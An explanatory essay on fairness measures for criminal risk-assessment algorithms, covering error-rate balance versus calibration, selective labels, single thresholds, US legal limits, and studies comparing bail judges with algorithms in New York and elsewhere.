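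When no easy improvements remain, a developer can balance error rates by making predictions worse for one group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* shows that reducing the quality of risk estimates for Black defendants can, in some circumstances, lower their false positive rate to match the rate for white defendants. The Black defendants whom the court then jails are "simply unlucky", in the paper's words, rather than the riskiest.

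A false positive rate can also fall without anyone being treated better. Suppose police start arresting more people from Group A for trivial offences, adding 500 people who would not reoffend and whom the tool correctly rates low risk. The tool still flags the same 150 non-reoffenders, but they are now 150 out of 1,000 non-reoffenders instead of 150 out of 500, so Group A's false positive rate falls from 30 to 15 per cent.

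Enforcing predictive parity can be just as harmful. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) trained a model on the ProPublica data and calculated the best decisions under different fairness rules. With one weighting of the different kinds of error, the best way to equalise PPVs was to detain white defendants with a risk above 27 per cent and defendants of other races with a risk above 5 per cent. Almost all defendants of other races were above that lower threshold. Detaining low-risk people from a group lowers its PPV, the share of its detainees who would reoffend, and so can bring it down to match another group's. The result depends on the weights, but it shows that a court could satisfy Northpointe's preferred measure by needlessly jailing low-risk people.

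Estimates of how much accuracy falls also depend on how accuracy is defined. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai adjusted a model of COMPAS data until it flagged Black and other defendants at nearly equal rates, and report that accuracy fell by 30.9 per cent for Black defendants and 4.5 per cent for everyone else. They call the results of balancing error rates equivalent. These losses appear to measure agreement with COMPAS's own risk label, since they say their original dataset could not show who reoffended. In a second dataset that did, the adjustment cut false negatives among Black defendants from 63 to two but raised false positives from 107 to 250, so total errors rose from 170 to 252. Among other defendants, total errors rose from 151 to 172.

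Their counts are hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the adjusted model overlooks high-risk Black defendants to equalise flagging rates, since that would produce more false negatives, not fewer. The rise in false positives suggests that the model flagged more people instead. Their argument that re-arrest is a biased measure may still be right, but these figures are not a good estimate of what must be given up for fairness. The figures describe only one adjusted model, and the work on equally accurate models suggests that others could do better.

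### Error rates when some outcomes are missing

All these calculations treat the outcomes as known, but selective labels can create a gap in error rates or hide one.

Suppose that each of two groups contains 100 people who would not reoffend if released. The tool flags 40 of them in one group and 20 in the other. Judges then jail 25 of the 40 flagged people in the first group and release everyone else:

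| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would not reoffend if released | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged | 40 | 20 |
| True false positive rate | 40% | 20% |
| Flagged and jailed | 25 | 0 |
| Released | 75 | 100 |
| Flagged, among those released | 15 | 20 |
| Measured false positive rate | 20% | 20% |

The tool wrongly flags people in the first group twice as often, yet the measured rates are equal because the calculation leaves out the 25 people it harmed most. A developer who adjusted the tool until the measured rates were equal would leave the true gap in place. Kallus and Zhou's *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) calls what remains after such a correction "residual unfairness" and works out when it arises.

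As Coston and colleagues note, ProPublica's data contain no information on defendants who stayed in jail. The true gap in false positive rates could be larger than the one ProPublica reported if flagged Black defendants were more likely to stay in jail than flagged white defendants, and smaller if they were less likely to.

Coston and colleagues measured the effect with 7,414 loan applications to an Australian bank, which sees defaults only on the loans it funds. They simulated both the funding decisions and the defaults, so they knew the outcome for every applicant. They compared the average risk scores of applicants from disadvantaged areas with those of applicants from other areas. For every method they tried, the gap was smaller among funded applicants than among all applicants.

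The missing outcomes of jailed defendants affect the two sides' measures differently. If judges rely only on the tool's score and on things unrelated to risk, then among people with the same score, those released are just as likely to reoffend as those in jail. An evaluator can therefore check calibration accurately using only the released people. Error rates are still wrong, as in the table, because jailing flagged people changes the mix of scores among those released. The evaluator can correct them by using the files of jailed defendants to estimate how many would have reoffended, which is essentially what Coston and colleagues do for refused loans. But if judges also act on signs of risk that aren't in the files, neither the calibration check nor the corrected error rates can be trusted without outside evidence about the people in jail.

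## Disagreement over which fairness measure should count

A court can't satisfy every fairness measure at once, so someone has to decide which ones matter. Long (2020) points out in *Fairness in machine learning* that calling the conflict a trade-off assumes that each measure captures something important. People who reject that assumption can avoid the trade-off, but they disagree about which measure to drop.

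### What a mistaken score does to people

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that Northpointe and ProPublica were answering different questions. If a high score means the same thing for Black and white defendants, a judge knows what to believe about anyone who gets one. But the judge also has to decide what to do, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In one of Hellman's examples, a doctor thinks it very unlikely that a bat has given a baby rabies, but recommends the injections anyway because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75 per cent sure that a man punched someone. The juror should find him liable if the victim sues, but should acquit him in a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one.

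Hellman therefore looks at the balance between the two kinds of mistake. If courts convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, everyone would call it discrimination. The two standards would also produce different ratios of wrongful convictions to wrongful acquittals. Hellman proposes dividing each group's false positive rate by its false negative rate, and calls it error ratio parity when the groups' results are equal. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. One would expect this pattern if someone had decided that missing a dangerous person was worse when that person was Black.

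Hellman accepts that unequal ratios don't prove that anyone made such a decision. Suppose that police in one town arrest the first 100 people they meet, while police in another arrest only people against whom they have strong evidence. Courts in both towns could apply the same standard of proof and still make very different proportions of mistakes. Hellman treats unequal ratios as grounds for suspicion and a reason to spend money on checking the data. Even decisions based on accurate data may prolong an old injustice. If people whose parents abused them reoffend more often, a parole board that counts the abuse against them may predict correctly, but it makes them suffer again for a wrong done to them.

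The legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks an evaluator should also count the effects on victims. Much violent crime occurs between people of the same race, so a tool that needlessly jails more Black defendants may also protect other Black people. Hellman replies by imagining an exam that gives many well-prepared men low grades. Unprepared men who never took the exam would face less competition for jobs, but that would not make the exam fair to the men who took it. This is a good reply if the question is fairness between defendants. But a court also has duties to victims, and the exam example is no reason to ignore them when choosing a policy.

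### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, argue for a different kind of equality, in which a court jails everyone above a certain risk threshold and releases everyone below it, regardless of race. The threshold depends on how the court weighs jail against crime. Jailing four people who each have a 25 per cent chance of committing a violent crime prevents one such crime on average. A court that thinks preventing one violent crime barely justifies jailing four people should set its threshold at 25 per cent.

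A single threshold usually gives groups different error rates, because the groups differ in how many of their members are above it. Suppose that each of two groups has 1,000 defendants, and that everyone has a risk of either 10 or 40 per cent:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 10%, released | 500 | 800 |
| Risk of 40%, jailed | 500 | 200 |
| Jailed but would not reoffend | 300 | 120 |
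| All who would not reoffend | 750 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 14% |

The court treats any two people with the same risk alike, and the false positive rates still differ by 26 points. To equalise the rates, it could jail 240 people in the second group whose risk is 10 per cent, or release about 320 people in the first group whose risk is 40 per cent. Either way, it would no longer treat equally risky people alike. The rates can differ even between groups with the same average risk, if one group has more people far above the average.

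Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best way to equalise false positive rates is to set a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a court jails ten people with a 10 per cent risk while releasing others in the same group with a 40 per cent risk. Nine of the ten would not reoffend. If the court released them and jailed 15 of the riskier people, nine of the 15 would not reoffend. The number of false positives would stay the same, but the court would prevent six crimes instead of one. A court that made every such swap would end up jailing the riskiest people within each group.

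They estimated what this would cost with a model of violent reoffending, built from ProPublica's records on 3,377 Broward County defendants. If the court jailed the riskiest 30 per cent under a single threshold, it would jail 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. The false positive rates would be 32 and 14 per cent. The table shows what would happen if the court still jailed 30 per cent of defendants but also had to meet a fairness requirement:

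| Requirement | Share of those jailed whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal jailing rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal jailing rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, such a requirement can harm both groups. The court jails white defendants who would otherwise be too low-risk to jail, and it releases riskier Black defendants. If they commit crimes after release, their victims would mostly come from their own communities.

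### Ways a single threshold can be unfair

A court could apply one threshold to calibrated scores and still discriminate. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of white defendants would reoffend, and the court jails anyone with a risk above 30 per cent. It uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a risk of 20 per cent. The scores are accurate on average at every level, yet only Black defendants go to jail. The researchers compare this to redlining, in which US lenders judged people only by their neighbourhood and so refused loans to some who were creditworthy. They know of no organisation that has deliberately built risk scores this way, but a careless developer could produce the same effect. A single threshold is therefore fair only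 if the scores use the relevant information about everyone.

Leaving out a defendant's sex can have a similar effect. A given COMPAS score corresponds to about the same reoffending rate for Black and white defendants, but not for men and women. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that applied the same cutoff to both would be stricter with women than with men who are equally likely to reoffend.

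A tool trained on arrests gives higher scores to people who live where the police catch a larger share of offenders. Under a single score threshold, people in those areas can therefore be classed as high risk at a lower probability of committing a crime than people elsewhere.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai emphasise that re-arrest data are biased, which makes any precise estimate of the trade-off between fairness and public safety doubtful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that it is smaller for serious crimes. But the bias is not a reason to prefer equal error rates, because an evaluator who uses arrests to decide who "would not reoffend" introduces the same bias into the false positive rate. The bias also doesn't always favour the same group, because police appear to solve a smaller share of assaults by Black offenders than by white offenders.

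Using a single threshold also means assuming that detention harms every defendant equally. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that a judge might make an exception for a defendant who is her children's only carer. If detention did more harm in one racial group than in another, the same reasoning could justify different thresholds by race.

The standard is also harder to check for judges than for machines. An evaluator can look up the threshold a developer chose for an algorithm, but has to infer a judge's from past decisions. A common method is to compare outcomes across groups, but *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains why this can mislead. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 70 per cent chance of repaying. If the approved applicants in one group all have a 95 per cent chance and those in another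 all have an 80 per cent chance, the repayment rates will make it look as if the bank demanded more of the first group. Simoiu and colleagues developed a test that estimates the thresholds and the spread of risk together, and applied it to traffic stops in North Carolina, but its results still depend on a statistical model of risk.

### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of the usual measures are not requirements of fairness. He imagines that everyone has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and that people go into one of two rooms at random. A predictor uses the label as each person's score and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 per cent. No other method could be expected to do as well, and this one ignores which room a person is in.

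Room A has 12 coins labelled 75 per cent and eight labelled 12.5 per cent. Room B has ten labelled 60 per cent and ten labelled 40 per cent. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
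| False positive rate (predicted heads, got tails) | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate (predicted tails, got heads) | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

Hedden considers 11 measures, and the predictor violates 10 of them even though the two rooms have equal base rates. One of the 10 is Hellman's error ratio, which is 3 in Room A and 1 in Room B. The predictor satisfies only calibration within groups, because people with a given label get heads at the stated rate in both rooms. It makes more mistakes in Room B simply because the coins there are closer to even. If the predictor is fair, then fairness can't require satisfying any of the 10 measures that the predictor violates.

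One objection is that race, unlike a randomly assigned room, affects both how people behave and what is in their records. Hedden agrees, and accepts that real groups with equal base rates would probably have more similar risks than his two rooms. But one fair case that fails a measure is enough to show that the measure isn't always necessary for fairness. He adds that the argument doesn't depend on coins. Someone could take a calibrated tool that predicts crime and send real people to the two rooms at random. The error rates might differ between the rooms, but nobody would think the tool was unfair to people because of their room.

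*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness measures. If they are right, equal error rates could be irrelevant for coins but necessary for defendants. Hedden's example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, but it can't show that they are fair in a criminal court, because only the random assignment makes them fair in the example. Hedden allows that unequal rates may be evidence of unfairness, which is close to Hellman's position.

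The case for calibration is weaker than the case against the other measures. Hedden says that if a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one group than for another, using it would treat people differently because of their group. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, objects that we don't apply this standard in ordinary life. For example, people don't think that a lack of calibration is enough to make a hiring process unfairly biased. Hellman adds that the direction of the error matters, because giving members of a group better scores than they deserve may be less troubling than giving them worse ones. The redlining example also shows that a calibrated score can still be used to discriminate.

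Calibration can also require a tool to take group membership into account. Hedden gives a version in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that the coins of people in Room A land heads 10 per cent of the time and those of people in Room B 30 per cent. A predictor that ignored rooms would have to give everyone the same score, which would be too high for one room or too low for the other. If fairness can't demand both calibration and blindness to groups, Hedden would drop the requirement of blindness.

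### Why race-specific thresholds raise legal objections

US law makes it hard for a court to equalise error rates by using different thresholds for Black and white defendants. The court would release some Black defendants while jailing white defendants with the same risk. That is an explicit racial classification by the government, so it would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Even with good intentions, the government would have to show that a compelling interest justified the classification. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this strengthens the case for a single threshold. Hellman, who is much more sympathetic to ProPublica's concern, also expects race-specific thresholds to fail in court.

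The law doesn't require equal error rates either. When a rule doesn't mention race, the Supreme Court asks whether officials adopted it because of its unequal effects or in spite of them. A developer who chooses predictive parity, knowing the error rates will differ, has not intended to harm anyone because of race. Hellman thinks choosing equal error rates would be just as lawful, as long as the developer could do so without using race explicitly.

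Hellman also thinks an algorithm could permissibly use race to decide which other facts count. If unstable housing predicted reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants, the tool could consider it only for white defendants. It would still apply the same principle to everyone by using only relevant facts, and the court would keep a single threshold. Better predictions would also reduce errors in both groups. As evidence that not every racial classification counts as unequal treatment, Hellman cites a federal trial court's refusal in 2000 to apply strict scrutiny to the census question about race. But that court relied on a distinction between collecting information and using it, and a risk tool would use it to decide who goes to jail. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions, which came after Hellman wrote, probably makes the argument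 harder to win.

Courts have been more willing to accept tools that consider sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes that Wisconsin scores men and women separately, and that the state's Supreme Court approved this in the *Loomis* case because it makes the scores more accurate. Loomis had challenged the use of sex only on due process grounds, so the court did not rule on whether it violated equal protection.

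### Looking beyond the single decision

Equal error rates, calibration and a single threshold all compare defendants with one another and take the rest of the system as given. A court that jailed half the harmless people in every group would have equal false positive rates, but it would wrong all the harmless people it jailed. If past discrimination has raised one group's base rate, changing who bears the errors does not address that discrimination. On this view, the conflict between the measures seems unavoidable partly because people debating them consider only one decision at a time.

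A court could instead change what happens to people with high scores. Hellman supports a proposal by Sandra Mayson that high-risk defendants should get help rather than jail. In the example with two groups, the first group's 300 false positives would then receive a service they didn't need, which is much less of a wrong than jailing them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest community supervision, or a higher threshold for everyone.

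Hedden compares the choice to charging drivers to enter a crowded city. The charge is harder on poor people, but a government can keep it simple and cut their taxes instead of designing complicated exemptions. Similarly, an accurate tool may be worth keeping while the government addresses inequality by other means. This argument is weaker if the government never does so, because defendants continue to bear the harm.

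Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of bias reflect the interests of the decision-maker, such as a lender's profits, and that research should instead examine how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both within and between groups. Welfare seems closer to what matters, but it is much harder to measure. An evaluator would need to know how a person's life would go with jail and how it would go with help, but can observe only one of these outcomes.

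A wider view also doesn't settle what a judge should do at a bail hearing. She can't reform the schools or the police during the hearing, and she still has to decide which defendants to hold. Hellman accepts that Mayson's proposal would be hard to put into practice. As long as courts jail some people based on risk, they need a standard for choosing whom to jail.

### How the choice of measure can reverse a ranking

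Suppose that a machine and a judge each decide the cases of the 2,000 defendants in the two groups above, and that each jails 700 people. The machine jails everyone with a risk of 40 per cent. The judge jails 360 of the high-risk people in the first group. From the second group, she jails all 200 high-risk people and 140 people with a risk of 10 per cent. On average, the results would be:

| | Machine | Judge |
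|---|---|---|
| Released people who reoffend | 130 | 172 |
| False positive rate, first and second group | 40% and 14% | 29% and 29% |
| False negative rate, first and second group | 20% and 50% | 42% and 41% |
| Share of those jailed who would reoffend, first and second group | 40% and 40% | 40% and 28% |
| Same risk threshold for both groups | Yes | No |

The machine does better on total reoffending, predictive parity and the use of a single threshold, while the judge does better on error-rate balance. The judge also does better on Hellman's ratio, which is about 0.7 for both groups under the judge, and 2 and 0.3 under the machine. But Hellman treats unequal ratios only as a reason to investigate. The risk estimates here are accurate by assumption, so the remaining question would be whether an earlier injustice had made the first group riskier.

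The reversal doesn't show that either of them predicts better. The judge may know everyone's risk as well as the machine does but care more about spreading errors evenly. Giving her more accurate scores would not settle the disagreement. If a machine did better than a judge on every measure, an evaluator would not have to choose between measures. Otherwise, an evaluator should commit to a measure before seeing the results, because anyone who chooses afterwards could use this table to support either side.

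## The claim that an algorithm outperforms bail judges

The best-known evidence that a machine can make better legal decisions than judges comes from bail hearings in New York City. In the 2018 version of their study, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could have cut missed court dates, which the study calls "crime", by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed court dates. The model predicted this outcome because New York law requires bail judges to focus on it.

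### What the judges missed

The data covered every arrest in the city from November 2008 to November 2013. Many cases never reached a decision about release, because the police had issued a ticket to appear or the court had closed the case at the first hearing. Excluding these left 758,027 cases, of which the researchers set aside 203,338 for a final check. In the remaining 554,689, judges had released 73.6 per cent of defendants, of whom 15.2 per cent missed a court date.

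The model used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including missed court dates, but not race or sex. It was built from gradient boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. On cases held back from training, its AUC among released defendants was 0.71, within the range reviewers have found for ordinary pretrial tools. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this figure can't show whether the model would improve on judges. Even a very accurate model couldn't improve on judges who already ranked defendants perfectly, while a weak one would improve on judges who released people at random.

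The model gave the 1 per cent of defendants it rated riskiest an average 62.6 per cent risk of missing court. Judges released nearly half of them, and 56.3 per cent of those released missed court.

The judges might have known about the risk and accepted it because they thought jail was very harmful. If so, the extra people jailed by stricter judges should mainly have been the next riskiest, but they weren't. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth. The algorithm could have picked all of these extra people from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third of the judges' extra detentions came from that group. The judges were jailing people with low predicted risk while releasing people with high predicted risk.

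### Which results come from court records

Outcomes for the defendants whom lenient judges released show that this ranking led to avoidable missed court dates or avoidable jailing. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9 per cent fewer missed court dates. Contraction, which adds the algorithm's detentions to those of the most lenient judges, would have cut missed court dates by 20.1 per cent with the same increase in jailing, or by 9.9 per cent with an increase of only 2.8 points. These figures do not depend on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released.

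The headline figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm decides every case again and can release people whom judges jailed. Per 1,000 defendants, the results are roughly:

| | Jailed | Miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
| Algorithm, with the same jailing | 264 | 85 |
| Algorithm, with the same number of missed court dates | 154 | 113 |

When the algorithm would have released someone the judge had jailed, the researchers estimated the missing outcome from released defendants with similar records. But the jailed defendants may have been riskier in ways that only the judge could see. The two tests of how lenient and strict judges use information missing from the data support contraction, but they can't show whether the jailed defendants were riskier, because they compare only defendants whom some judge released.

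Kleinberg and colleagues give two replies. The first treats the simulation as a series of swaps. Each swap jails one person the judge released and releases one person the judge jailed. Most of the gain comes from the jailings, and court records can confirm that part. Late in the series, the algorithm even releases people of above-average risk, because the benefit of jailing the others still outweighs the added risk.

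The second reply is a worst-case calculation. Suppose that the most lenient judges release 80 per cent of defendants at some level of predicted risk. The researchers assume that up to 80 per cent of defendants at that level behave as predicted and that all the rest would certainly miss court, which means the lenient judges never jail anyone needlessly. The algorithm would then keep 58.3 per cent of its reduction in missed court dates and 44.2 per cent of its reduction in jailing, leaving reductions of about 14 and 19 per cent. The jailing figure shrinks more because it depends on releasing people whom judges had held. This calculation still assumes that chance decides which judge hears a case, but it is strong evidence against the idea that the whole gain is an illusion.

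The researchers repeated the simulation with 151,461 felony cases from 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009, this time predicting either a missed court date or a re-arrest. The algorithm reduced these failures by 18.8 per cent at the same release rate, or jailing by 24.5 per cent at the same failure rate. The data didn't identify individual judges, so the researchers couldn't use contraction to check the result.

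### Whether the judges had other aims

A judge who releases someone likely to miss court may be saving the jail place for someone more dangerous. If so, an algorithm that predicts only missed court dates should do worse than judges on violence. In the simulation it did better on every type of re-arrest:

| Outcome | Change with the same amount of jailing |
|---|---|
| Missed court date | −24.7% |
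| Any re-arrest | −11.1% |
| Re-arrest for a violent crime | −15.0% |
| Re-arrest for murder, rape or robbery | −13.3% |

An algorithm trained to predict arrests for murder, rape and robbery reduced those arrests by 57.3 per cent, and its decisions still led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' did. Fear of violence therefore can't easily explain the judges' choices, although these figures depend on imputation and on using arrests to measure crime.

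The published claim that the gains are compatible with smaller racial disparities holds only if the algorithm is constrained. Without a constraint, Black and Hispanic people would have made up about the same share of the jail population as they did under the judges (90.1 per cent compared with 88.9 per cent). In one constrained version, the researchers ranked white, Black and Hispanic defendants separately and stopped jailing Black and Hispanic defendants when the numbers reached the judges' totals. This version kept almost all of the reduction in missed court dates, and the algorithm still outperformed the judges under stricter limits. But ranking groups separately means using different risk thresholds by race, which US courts might not allow. Jail composition is also only one measure of disparity, and the algorithm that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull later built did worse than New York judges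 on another.

Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the judges faced limits that the algorithm did not. The algorithm's gains were similar when it had to match the city's release rate in every three-month period, which suggests that the gains did not arise because full jails forced judges to release risky people. The riskiest people whom judges released without any bail missed court about as often as the riskiest people released overall, so the high-risk releases don't seem to be explained by judges mistakenly setting bail too low for people they meant to jail.

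The data did not include jobs or families, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence in a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions, and their decisions agreed with the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who were already pursuing their aims well would have ignored the guidelines.

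That inference is weaker than it looks, because judges may follow a recommendation in order to protect themselves. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to mistakes harming a judge less when an algorithm recommended the same decision. The Philadelphia judges could have changed their decisions for this reason even if their own predictions had been good.

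### A model of the judge does better than the judge

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant. Its training data didn't include who missed court, so it could only copy the judges' habits. When the researchers used it to choose which defendants to jail, it did better than the judges.

An invented example shows how a copy can improve on the original. A judge hears the cases of 100 people with long records, of whom 40 would miss court, and 100 with short records, of whom 10 would. She mostly jails people with long records, but she releases 20 who seem sincere and jails 20 people with short records who seem nervous. If sincerity and nervousness have nothing to do with returning to court, the results on average are:

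| | Long records released | Short records released | Miss court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 80 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Model of the judge | 0 | 100 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

The model's only input is the records, so it learns that this judge usually jails people with long records. If it has to jail 100 people, it picks the 100 with long records, following her general rule without her exceptions. If her exceptions had been good, so that only two of the 20 sincere people and two of the 80 others missed court, her total would have been four and she would have easily beaten the model.

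In New York, the exceptions judges made did harm on average. The extra jailing by the second most lenient fifth of judges cut missed court dates by 9.9 per cent. The same amount of extra jailing would have cut them by 13.4 per cent if the model of the judges had chosen whom to jail, and by 20.1 per cent if the algorithm trained on defendants' behaviour had chosen. The model of the judges therefore closed about a third of the gap between the judges and the algorithm. The rest of the gap reflects errors the model copied from the judges, who also give some recorded facts the wrong weight. Kleinberg and colleagues think judges pay too little attention to criminal records.

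The model might have done better because it combined the judgments of many judges, as an average of many guesses is often better than a single guess. To test this, the researchers built separate models of individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. Each of these models also did better than the stricter groups of real judges.

The researchers conclude that judges treat things outside the file as informative when they are mostly noise. Eye contact, for example, may impress a judge more than it should. Events outside the courtroom can also add noise. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who both worked on the New York study, cite research by Eren and Mocan in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. The effect was larger for judges who had studied at the university.

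Noise would also explain why the judges struggled most with high-risk defendants. They treated low-risk defendants consistently, but some high-risk defendants had a high predicted chance of jail and others a low one. Some of this apparent noise may reflect other aims, such as keeping parents with their children.

### From a simulation to a courtroom

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation assumes judges would accept every recommendation. They note that the true effect could be smaller if judges overruled the algorithm badly, or larger if they overruled it well. Evidence from real courts gives reason for caution. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, but there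 was no robust evidence of less reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Sentencing differs from bail, but researchers have tested machine advice to bail judges directly in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

The New York algorithm was also more sophisticated than the tools courts have. Most of those tools rely on older statistical methods, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who could find only one machine-learning tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A court therefore can't infer much about a nine-item points table from the success of boosted trees trained on hundreds of thousands of cases.

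Kleinberg and colleagues report that machine learning gave gains 25 per cent larger than those from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, so the simpler method achieved four-fifths of the improvement. But the choice of method matters more for a system that warns judges about a few very risky people, because the two methods agreed on fewer than a third of the defendants they placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of the released defendants whom only the machine-learning model placed in that group, 54 per cent missed court, compared with 40 per cent of those whom only the regression placed there.

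New York's judges already received recommendations from a local non-profit, based on a six-item checklist that covered, for instance, whether the defendant had a phone, a local address and someone coming to court in support. So the algorithm outperformed judges who had only weak statistical help. Among people arrested for felonies, 16 per cent of those the non-profit did not recommend for release missed court, compared with 11 per cent overall. Ludwig and Mullainathan later acknowledged that some algorithms in criminal justice had proved no more accurate than the judges they were meant to correct, and blamed poor construction.

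### Testing judges without knowing what they want

Most of the argument about aims arises because Kleinberg and colleagues had to name the outcomes that judges care about. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test of whether accurate predictions, combined with some weighting of jail against misconduct, could explain a judge's decisions. The test allows this weighting to differ between judges.

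Suppose that 40 per cent of the younger defendants a judge releases fail. She also jails some older defendants, and the records of more lenient judges show that at most 25 per cent of them could have failed if released. However harmful she thinks jail is, she could have had fewer failures by jailing some of the younger defendants instead of some of the older ones. If she is predicting accurately, she must care about age for its own sake. The test therefore requires assuming that certain characteristics matter to judges only as signs of risk. That is a weaker assumption than specifying everything judges want, but someone still has to defend it for each characteristic.

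Rambachan applied the test to New York pretrial decisions and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. These are consistent errors in how judges read defendants' characteristics, rather than random day-to-day variation. The figure is a minimum because a judge who predicts badly can still pass the test if some set of preferences could account for her decisions.

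Replacing all of these judges' decisions with an algorithm's had ambiguous results, which depended on the relative weight a policymaker gave to jailing people and to misconduct. A judge may misjudge some kinds of defendant and still know useful things about others, and full replacement loses that knowledge. Rambachan found a stronger argument for using the algorithm only in the kinds of case where the mistakes occur.

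### Scoring judges who overrule a tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares bail judges with a risk assessment tool they were actually using. It studies a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to give bail judges such a tool. Judges there often overruled the tool's recommendations, jailing people with low scores and releasing people with high ones.

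An override can reflect a different view of the defendant's risk or just a preference for jailing more or fewer people. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at that judge's release rate. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 144 of them fail, or 18 per cent. The evaluator sets the tool's cutoff so that it would also release 800. If 120 of those 800 would have failed, or 15 per cent, the judge's overrides led to 24 extra failures. A judge who differed from the tool only in being more lenient would have the same failure rate as the tool once the cutoff was adjusted to match the judge's release rate.

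The judge jailed some of the tool's 800, so the evaluator has to estimate how many of them would fail. Angelova and colleagues did this by extending a line to a judge who releases everyone, using only defendants with scores at or below the cutoff. They repeated this for many cutoffs to cover all the judges' release rates.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the tool, including nearly 70 per cent whose overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the tool on both accuracy and fairness. The pattern was similar with other cutoffs, and when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones. The tool's advantage is therefore unlikely to come only from a narrow choice of target.

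The better judges had similar release rates, political affiliations and years of experience to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overruled the tool about as often and for defendants with similar records. They differed in their use of information that the tool lacked. When the researchers built models to imitate both groups, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done with judges in New York, the better judges outperformed their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The New York finding that exceptions are mostly noise is therefore true of most judges in this city, but not all.

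In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford to pay. The weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants after a case in which someone had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

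The better judges may owe some of their success to the help they ordered for defendants. They more often made treatment or counselling a condition of release, which could have lowered their failure rates by keeping people out of trouble, even if they judged risk no better than other judges. In that case, a court might still want more judges like them, but training the others only to predict risk would leave out part of what made these judges successful.

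### The part of the claim that survives

The safest version of the New York claim is about ranking defendants by risk. Many judges release people whom a statistical model, given the same recorded facts, can identify as likely to miss court, and they jail others who pose less risk. Court records support this without imputation, and the study of overrides found a similar weakness in judges who had a working tool.

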